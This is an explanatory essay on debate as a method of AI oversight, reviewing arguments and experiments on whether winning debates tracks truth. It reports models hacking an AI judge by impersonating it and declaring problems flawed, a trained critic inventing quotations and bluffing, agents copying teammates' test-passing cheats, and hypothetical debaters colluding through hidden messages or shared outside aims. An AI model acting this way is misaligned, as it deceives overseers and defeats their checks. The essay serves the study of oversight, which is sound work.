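Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that a judge could ignore the instructions for good reasons. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that rewarding this would do more good than rewarding Alice. The judge knows that 4 is correct, but the verdict also trains the debaters, so a judge who cares about the consequences may choose Bob to encourage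 more statements like his.

If the debaters are capable enough, they will nearly always know something more valuable than the answer to the question. The winning statements would then have little to do with what was asked, even if nobody lied or manipulated anyone. In the hospital's contest, a system could win a debate about the dose of one drug by revealing that another drug is contaminated, and the doctors might be right to reward it.

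One commenter objected that the judge can use both answers whichever one wins, so the judge could vote for 4 and still act on Bob's plan. Collman replied that the verdict affects what debaters say in future. He compared the situation to a debate in a burning building about when to have lunch. One debater suggests one o'clock and the other reports the fire. Most people would want to encourage the second debater.

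The judge could also follow the rules this time and ask about extinction later. Collman answers that delay can be harmful, and that a skilled debater would say so. Another objection is that if ignoring questions is harmful, a rational judge would refuse to reward it, so the problem arises only with judges who can be manipulated. He agrees that manipulation is part of the danger. But because judges will sometimes be right to reward a non-answer, people could no longer treat one as a sign that something has gone wrong, which makes manipulation harder to detect.

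Choosing judges who are devoted to the rules might not help, since a debater may talk them out of it. Limiting answers to "yes" or "no", or to a fixed list of options, would largely solve the problem in practice, but a debater could then no longer point out that the question rests on a mistake. Having judges look at one small part of a debate at a time should also help, because they might see a request to break the rules without the argument for it.

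Collman is over 99% confident that the problem exists under optimal play, but only 70% confident that it has no trivial fix and will matter in practice. It is a minor worry in a debate about drug doses with a few possible answers. It matters more for an AI that has beaten every rival on open-ended questions, because some of its wins may not have depended on whether its answers were correct.

### Do better debaters help the truth?

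Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that people underestimate debate because they picture two humans arguing, when a better comparison is a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. Small mistakes would rarely go unnoticed, so judges could fairly treat a single one as decisive. Ngo also points out that human reasoning works fairly well in hostile conditions. According to a theory by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, people evolved to reason largely to justify themselves and to assess what others tell them. This makes them biased, but they have still managed to do science. To avoid a catastrophe, judges only have to recognise a catastrophic plan, which should be easier than settling every subtle question.

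Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that people can tell good arguments from bad ones only up to a point. Human judgement developed among other humans, who had a limited ability to search for misleading arguments. He imagines an AI that tries to write sentences that a human operator will each rate as highly as possible. To be useful, it has to search harder than a person could, and at some point it will find sentences that exploit flaws in the operator's judgement.

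A simple model shows why harder selection can make ratings less informative. Let U be how convincing an argument is, V how sound it is, and D everything else that makes it convincing, so that U = V + D. If V and D are independent and normally distributed around zero, an argument with convincingness u has an expected soundness of

u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D))

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If V and D vary equally, an argument with u = 3 has an expected soundness of 1.5. If the variance of D is ten times as large, even an argument with u = 11 has an expected soundness of only 1.

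In this model the most convincing argument is still better than average. Yudkowsky worries that a wider search finds places where D is much larger than anyone has seen before. Early search engines, for example, could find omelet recipes by counting how often a page used the word "omelet", until spammers began filling pages with the word to attract visitors.

Ngo accepted this argument and considered it a reason to use debate. He hoped that an opponent would let people judge more complex arguments reliably, and that debate would keep working long enough to help researchers find a better method.

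Yudkowsky's imagined AI has no opponent. In a debate the other side can reply, so much depends on whether a bad argument still appeals to the judge after the reply. If Bob can explain the trick and the judge then discounts it, training will not favour tricks. If the trick stops the judge from taking in Bob's explanation, stronger debaters will only search harder for the judge's weaknesses. The corrections that Costello and colleagues tested support the first possibility for fairly ordinary persuasion, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI that can search through far more arguments than any person could. Showing the judge only one small step at a time, as in doubly-efficient debate, should leave less room for such tricks.

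### Testing a judge with false conclusions

One proposal is to reward AIs for showing that they can fool the judge. Developers would ask an AI to make the best case it can for a claim, and then for its opposite. If the judge accepts both cases, at least one of the accepted conclusions is false. Nobody needs to know which one, so the test works even on questions that people can't answer.

The hospital could try this with A by choosing 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and having A debate each question twice, once for each answer. Different doctors would have to judge the two debates, since anyone who saw both would notice the contradiction. If A won both debates on 20 questions, the doctors would have accepted at least 20 false answers. Persuasion would then explain much of A's perfect record.

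Developers could use the same test to improve the rules, by looking for rules that rarely let an AI win both sides of the same debate. Strict rules, such as a ban on ambiguous words, would probably also prevent debaters from proving some true claims, and developers would have to accept that trade-off. They might find that debate works well for mathematics or computer code but badly for politics.

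A rule can also pass the test by being biased. If judges always reject one of the two conclusions, an AI can never win from both sides, however bad the judging is. The proposal therefore limits which rules AIs may suggest and checks whether different acceptable rules favour the same conclusions.

The test also assumes that the AI tries equally hard on both sides. If A wanted the hospital to trust its doctors' verdicts, it could deliberately argue badly for the false answers. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, because A may have chosen not to fool anyone, whereas winning from both sides means it definitely fooled someone.

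## In experiments, does skill at winning go with truth?

In most experiments on debate, researchers take questions with known answers, assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, and count how often the judge picks the right one. They don't ask one AI to win from both sides of a question. If the debaters are copies of one model, neither is more skilled, so the judge's accuracy is the true side's share of the wins. If the accuracy is 76%, for example, a debater facing its own copy wins 76% of the time when it has the true answer and 24% when it has the false one.

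A judge who already knew most of the answers would score well even without a debate, so researchers compare debate with letting the judge answer alone, and with consultancy. Some also check whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls as the debaters get better at winning. If accuracy fell, trusting an undefeated AI would be risky, because the best debater in a pool might also be the best at defending falsehoods.

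### Pixels, passages and human debaters

The experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only a few pixels of each picture. The debaters saw the whole picture and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

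These debaters were programs that searched ahead through possible games. They used no language, and they could choose which pixels to show but not misreport them. Random pixels are also a weak comparison, since one honest helper choosing all six might have done better than the debate.

Experiments with people and written arguments were less successful. While OpenAI's human players were struggling with obfuscated arguments in physics, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension. In their two studies, published in 2022, people argued for right and wrong answers to hard questions about long passages. One-turn debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate, and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* reports the same result for two turns.

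Longer and more flexible debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues. The debaters, again people, had read a whole short story, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, where the consultant's assigned answer was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the mistakes in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote evidence that the other side leaves out.

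The judges had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand, so Michael and colleagues left open whether debate would work on political or ethical questions, or on ones that draw on a large body of scientific knowledge. The benefit of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

### More persuasive models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models. Their debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the instructions told judges to trust only those. With the strongest debaters, judges chose the right answer of two this often:

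| Judge | Answering alone | After a consultancy | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much but not all of the gap.

To vary the debaters' skill, Khan and colleagues had each model write up to 16 versions of an argument. Another model, which hadn't read the story either, then picked the version it rated most persuasive. Nobody told the models which answers were true. This method produced 20 debaters of different strengths, which competed in a tournament.

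The researchers rated the debaters with the Elo system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games for every one it loses. Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters who were stronger overall. Between equal debaters, an advantage of about 200 points means the judge picks the right answer 76% of the time. But in consultancy, as consultants became more persuasive, their arguments for wrong answers improved more than their arguments for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

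This is the best evidence from that period that skill at winning goes with truth, but it has two weaknesses. First, the contrast with consultancy is partly due to a gullible judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time, and a judge that agrees with every consultant will be right about half the time. Second, the trend in debate was unclear among the strongest models, those at the level of GPT-4, which matter most for predicting what later models would do.

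### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to make the judge less expert than the debaters, but it creates an unusual kind of ignorance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the debaters' only advantage was that they were more capable models than most of the judges.

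Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it did not beat letting the judge read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, so the success with stories did not carry over to mathematics. Khan and colleagues had found the same in a few tests without hidden text, though in those tests the judge was the same model as the debaters.

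Kenton and colleagues also found a weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy than earlier work had. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate judges across a range of tasks.

The difference probably arises because debaters can quote the story, and the judge can rely on an exact quotation without following complicated reasoning. More skilled debaters find better quotations, and the story usually contains more good ones for the right answer. A debater defending a wrong answer has to use sentences that mislead out of context, and the opponent can quote the context.

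When the judge and the debaters all see the same algebra problem, neither debater has a new fact to reveal. One offers a correct derivation and the other offers one with a mistake in it. Debate can help only if the judge can check a step that it would not have found itself. A weaker judge may be unable to tell which derivation is correct, and a stronger one may not need help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise suggest that some of the gains on stories hidden from the judge came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

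When debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot, debate favours the truth only if the judge can verify what they reveal. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes debates about images in which the judge cannot see the image and has only the debaters' descriptions. It warns that an eloquent model can lead such a judge to the wrong answer by making up details.

The doctors on the hospital's panel could be in either position. If A has read a trial report that they haven't, an exact quotation from it might settle the question. If A draws a surprising conclusion from test results that everyone has seen, they have to judge the reasoning.

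### Training a model to win

Picking the best of 16 drafts makes a model's arguments more persuasive without changing the model. The 2018 proposal was to train debaters through self-play, which could find strategies that the original model would rarely produce. Researchers at Anthropic tried training debaters in 2023 but saw no significant rise in the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to get one, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and the same kind of hidden stories. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches and played out the rest of the debate from both. They then trained it to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts, partly to stop it agreeing with whoever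 was speaking.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate through self-play, which raised its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although self-play did not reward the model for being right. The researchers also trained consultants, which became more convincing without making the judge more accurate.

What the models learned may explain the difference. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debater's new style also worked on a judge that was not used in its training. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

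Debate was supposed to work because each side can refute the other's lies. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by removing the replies in stages:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who is right half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, with the judge's two scores averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side sees and can answer the other's opening | 77% |

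Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points, and 7 of those came from hearing a case for each answer, without either side replying to the other. Debates with one turn, where nobody could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those with two. Either the models were bad at refutation or the judge ignored it. So the experiment supports debate as a method, but gives little support to the central claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

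### What recent judges gain from debate

All of these experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, whatever the models believe. Carro and colleagues (2025) did check what the models believed, and found them more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in consultancies as well as in debates. But the questions had no agreed answers, so the result links winning to sincerity rather than to truth.

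A year later, the same group returned to questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). About half started with a correct general belief about their topic, and half with a mistaken one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific point, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The debaters knew more than their judges but had no hidden text.

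People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate therefore improved accuracy without hidden evidence, among judges who often held mistaken beliefs. But the gain was modest, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. Only about 90 people read debates and about 80 questioned a consultant, too few to be sure that final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy.

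Verdicts were more accurate when judges were confident. Across the 2026 debates that people judged individually or before a group discussion, 61% of verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those in which the judge reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Small groups also did better when they voted. With votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy.

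AI judges gave less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters for training because developers would use a model to judge most debates, and a small model could be less accurate after a debate than if it had answered the question directly.

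### A critic the judge can use

Elasky and colleagues studied how the judges that benefit differ from those that don't. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, then judged whether the solution was correct.

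No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, which makes consultancy a stronger competitor than in most earlier studies, where the consultant had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so it could not do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

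| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without a critic | Judge checked for itself, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
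| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler set of instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judge also checked less after hearing the critic, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. The study had only five pairs, and both problems occurred in the same two, so it can't show how much each one matters.

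Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. One objection from the critic was enough, and further rounds of argument changed hardly any verdicts, much as in the study by Arnesen and colleagues.

In practice, developers can therefore measure two of the conditions from the hospital's contest, a capable rival and a competent judge. When the hospital tests the rivals with planted errors, it could also check whether they catch more of those errors than the doctors do alone, and whether the doctors look up the disputed fact or side with whoever sounds more confident.

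### Winning more often with worse answers

For developers who use debate for training, the accuracy of the model's answers matters more than the judge's accuracy. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, measured the accuracy of the answers directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, abstract puzzles and formal mathematics, and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers then selected the solutions that a weaker judge liked best, to imitate the effect of training without doing any.

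Whether more wins meant better answers depended on both the task and the presence of a critic. On the programming problems, selecting more strictly for the judge's approval made solutions win more often but be correct less often, because the judge had weaknesses that happened to favor some wrong solutions. When the judge also read a criticism of each solution, the win rate fell and accuracy rose. On the puzzles, strict selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even with no critic.

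Selecting the critic for winning made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary critic that simply followed its instructions. The researchers caution that they could have missed small benefits, and that they might not have selected hard enough for a stronger critic to matter.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out the full training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge decides what to reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

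One model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A smaller model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy without Bob.

Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and wrote comments while pretending to be the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge in about 90% of its solutions.

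With Bob in the game, accuracy rose and stayed up. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training directly on the answer key. The gain of about two points is small, but it is 45% of the gain from using the answer key. The stability may matter more, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

But Bob didn't become honest. In one version, his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but he got more reward whenever Alice lost, so he learned to find fault with nearly everything. With no length limit, he won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with long criticisms, so the researchers had to impose one. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could reply, her accuracy recovered nearly to its level with the better judge,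 although Bob kept bluffing.

The same model played both Alice and Bob, so its training taught it both to solve problems more accurately and to bluff. Kenton and colleagues also mention a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which answers improved while the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. Debate training can therefore improve an AI's answers while also teaching it to argue misleadingly. How trustworthy the AI seems depends partly on which role people examine.

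### How much more often does the true side win?

For someone deciding whether to believe an AI because it won, the most useful figure is how much more often it wins when it is right. Let t be a debater's chance of winning with a true answer, and f its chance of winning with a false one. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is true after a win = odds beforehand × t / f

If t and f are equal, the win is no evidence that the answer is right. The table gives rough values for debates between equally skilled sides, using the accuracy figures above. Its last column gives the probability that a winning answer is right, assuming that 80% of a debater's answers are right.

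| Study and judge | t | f | t / f | Chance that a winning answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people, hidden story | 88% | 12% | 7.3 | 97% |
| Michael and colleagues, people, hidden story | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 95% |
| Arnesen and colleagues, AI judge, hidden story | 77% | 23% | 3.3 | 93% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge, hidden story | 76% | 24% | 3.2 | 93% |
| Carro and colleagues, people, nothing hidden | 58% | 42% | 1.4 | 84% |

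A win was much stronger evidence that an answer was right when the debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't read. In the one study in the table where nothing was hidden from the judge, a win raised the chance that the answer was right only from 80% to 84%.

These values may be too favourable for an AI that chooses its own answers. In the experiments, the researchers had usually assigned the false answer, and the debater defending it might have known that it was weak. A model that makes its own mistake presumably has some argument that convinced it, and the same argument may convince the judge. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues tested this with consultants that chose which answer to defend. The judge was as likely to believe them when they chose wrongly as when they chose correctly, so t / f was about 1. With an opponent added, the judge accepted wrong choices much less often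 but rejected a few more right ones.

The ratio also depends on the rival. If the hospital's system A is so much better than the other nine that it would have won even with false answers, then t and f are both 100%, and its 450 wins are no evidence that its answers were right. A would have the same record if it had won because it was always right. Having A argue both sides of some questions, as in the earlier test of the doctors, would help tell these cases apart.

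None of the studies described here measured what the winning debaters were aiming at. The closest test came from Kenton and colleagues, who told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought her peak accuracy to about the same level as without the instruction, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This shows that rewards can override an instruction, but not how they would affect an aim the model had learned for itself. A model whose aim was to win now and misbehave later would also have solved the problems. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work both learned misalignment and whether debate training reduces scheming or deception.

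## What if the rivals are weaker, alike or cooperating?

A's 450 wins are better evidence if its rivals could have exposed its mistakes and had a reason to do so. Suppose A recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and the doctors would reject the answer if anyone explained the mistake. A still wins if the rival misses the mistake, or notices it and keeps quiet. If the rival finds a mistake with probability c and mentions what it finds with probability m, the wrong answer survives with probability

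1 − cm

A rival that finds 90% of A's mistakes but mentions only a third of them reveals 30% of the mistakes, fewer than a rival that finds 40% and mentions them all.

### Beating weaker rivals

Irving and colleagues wanted evenly matched debaters. Two copies of one model meet this condition automatically, but the hospital's contest is between different systems.

The ratings from Khan and colleagues' tournament give a rough idea of how much a mismatch matters. With a language model as the judge, having the true answer was worth about 200 Elo points between equal debaters. The table is based on the assumptions that this advantage is the same between unequal debaters and that 80% of A's answers are right.

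| A's rating compared with its rival's | A wins with a true answer | A wins with a false answer | Chance that a winning answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 24% | 3% | 97% |
| Equal | 76% | 24% | 93% |
| 200 points higher | 91% | 50% | 88% |
| 400 points higher | 97% | 76% | 84% |
| 800 points higher | 99.7% | 97% | 80% |

A win over a rival rated 800 points lower adds almost nothing to the 80% the hospital started with. Wins over stronger rivals would be much better evidence, but a system that beats everyone in a pool is usually the strongest there, so it has none.

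*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures persuasiveness and judge accuracy separately. It measures a debater's persuasiveness by its win rate against a different model, with each model arguing both sides. It measures the judge's accuracy only in debates between identical copies of a model.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a mismatch in ability between the debaters and the judge. They had models of varying ability play four oversight games and fitted curves to the results. The curves imply that when the overseer is 400 points of general ability below the system it oversees, oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, even with the best choice of intermediate models as stepping stones. In the other three games, including one about finding malicious code hidden in a program, the figure was below 14%. Success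 fell further when the overseen system was more capable. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters became no better at fooling them, which is encouraging for debate. But the study doesn't show what happens when one debater is 400 points better than the other.

Equal ability may not be enough if the rules favour one role. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms, to 150 words at most, even though he and Alice were the same model. This left him less room to explain a subtle error. In preliminary experiments, they tried a critic that didn't train alongside Alice, and it worked no better than having no critic. A fixed critic had been good enough in the earlier experiment, which only selected among 50 drafts, perhaps because selection puts less pressure on the judge than training does.

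A rival may also recognise a mistake but fail to convince the judge of it. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when Kenton and colleagues trained him with an answer key, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

### Rivals with the same blind spots

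Copies are equally strong, but they may miss the same mistakes. If nine rivals each spot half of A's mistakes independently, all nine will miss a given mistake only once in 512 times. But if they all miss the same half, they catch no more mistakes than one rival would.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, rather than the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The hospital's best rivals may therefore also be the most alike.

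The judge can share the mistake too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the first model marked wrong answers as correct if they matched its own.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When only one model is right, debate could in principle make better use of it than a vote does, because a lone rival with the right answer can beat A if it convinces the judge. One unusual rival may therefore help the hospital more than several typical ones.

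Choosing rivals from different companies is an obvious remedy, but it may not achieve much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same claims separately, and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

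p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the rate of shared acceptance of false claims was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method, that rate was slightly higher across families.

The formula helps explain why. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept about 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family would lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the shared errors are 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the hospital would do better to measure its own systems than to rely on who built them.

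Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without an answer key. For example, two models separately judge the claim that 61 is less than 72, and then the opposite claim. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as both being right.

These studies may exaggerate the problem for debate, because the models answered alone and had no reason to look for each other's mistakes. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, even though it was a copy of the model it criticised. But giving a copy a reason to object does not ensure that it objects to the right things. The 2026 debates by Carro and colleagues also used two copies of one model, and both were instructed not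 to concede. A rival that is not allowed to concede will always object, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected.

### When there are no lies left to catch

A rival may once have been able to expose A's lies but since lost the ability. Irving and colleagues feared this could happen once training has made both debaters honest. If only one debate in 10,000 contains a lie, a debater that can't catch lies loses almost no reward, so training does little to preserve the skill. Once lying wins debates again, lies become common and training again rewards debaters for catching them. The debaters could keep cycling through these strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and an AI that entered a contest when its rivals couldn't catch lies might go undefeated by lying.

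One remedy is to keep earlier versions of the debaters and train against them too. The first AlphaGo was trained this way, though later versions worked without it. Irving and colleagues say that this sometimes prevents bad cycles but isn't guaranteed to.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%, and they saw no clear cycling afterwards. But even at her best, Alice got about a quarter of her answers wrong, so Bob always had mistakes to find. The result is therefore weak evidence about debaters that almost never make mistakes.

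Irving and colleagues point out a tension between two things that make people safer, which are debaters that stay honest throughout training and debate that can correct a sudden return to lying. If safety depends only on the debaters staying honest, a large enough disturbance could end it. Developers could plant false arguments during training so that the debaters stay practised at correcting lies.

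### Rewards that make silence pay

Some rules that would improve a discussion between people could discourage AI debaters from exposing each other's flaws. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* considers a rule under which both sides lose if the debate is inconclusive. In its example, Bob notices a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5 percentage points but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

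Suppose that Bob's chance of winning is 50% if he says nothing, and 55% if he objects and the judge isn't confused. If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win to each side, objecting gives him an average of

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545

wins, so he should object. If confusion means that both sides lose, he gets only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. He then does better to keep quiet, and the judge never hears about the fatal flaw.

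Rewarding both debaters when both make good proposals causes a similar problem. Whenever the total reward can change, a debater has to weigh the benefit of exposing its opponent against the benefit of keeping the total high. The post suggests checking any new rule by imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and asking whether the rule would give them a conflict of interest.

Cooperation can still help some judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models resolve their disagreement step by step. With one pair of models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed answer than to decide between two sophisticated opponents. But if both models make the same mistake, or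 both try to lead the judge into it, they may agree on the wrong answer.

### Aims outside the game

Opposed rewards give the debaters opposite interests in the verdict. They may still have a common interest in something else. Holland and colleagues write a debater's total payoff as

Φ + λΨ

where Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ is its success at some further aim, and λ is how much it cares about that aim. Their paper considers one debater with a hidden aim, but we can give the same aim to both.

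Suppose Alice's argument contains a hidden message that would raise Ψ by 1 for both debaters. Bob could raise his chance of winning from 50% to 90% by exposing it, but the message would then fail. He gains 0.4 and loses λ, so if λ is more than 0.4, he keeps quiet, even though the rewards for winning are still perfectly opposed. Training rewards only the 0.4, so it should teach Bob to speak up if he tries it often enough to learn.

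Two debaters can also cooperate if they have learned different aims. A commenter on *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* imagines a judge who presses a button if Alice wins. In training, current flows through a wire whenever the button is pressed. Alice may learn to want the button pressed, while Bob learns to want no current. They can then persuade the judge to cut the wire and press the button, which gives both what they want.

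Different beliefs can have the same effect. If Alice wants to please someone and thinks a sweet is chocolate, while Bob wants to harm them and thinks it is poison, both will encourage that person to eat it. The post replies that copies of one model would agree about the sweet, which removes most such cases. But copies also seem especially likely to share an aim outside the game.

### Agents that copied a teammate's cheating

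Recent evidence shows that models can behave much worse around other models than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each had one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code just to get past a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

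When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, including whether an automatic check had accepted it. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures are for one OpenAI model. Vaid found the same pattern in the other OpenAI models and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Which models behave better may depend on the set-up, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

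The agents were teammates rather than opponents. They lost nothing when another agent's cheat succeeded and gained nothing by exposing it, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would collude. But it suggests that the hospital couldn't rely on testing each rival alone to predict how it would behave in the contest. For example, if systems could read the transcripts of earlier debates, they might learn to copy a trick that had fooled the doctors instead of exposing it.

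Rejecting the trick might not be enough to stop this. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. When an honest teammate posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted or rejected it, compared with 82% who saw the same warning after the check had accepted the cheat. Debate has an advantage here because the rival can object before the judge decides.

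### Two debaters that would both seize power

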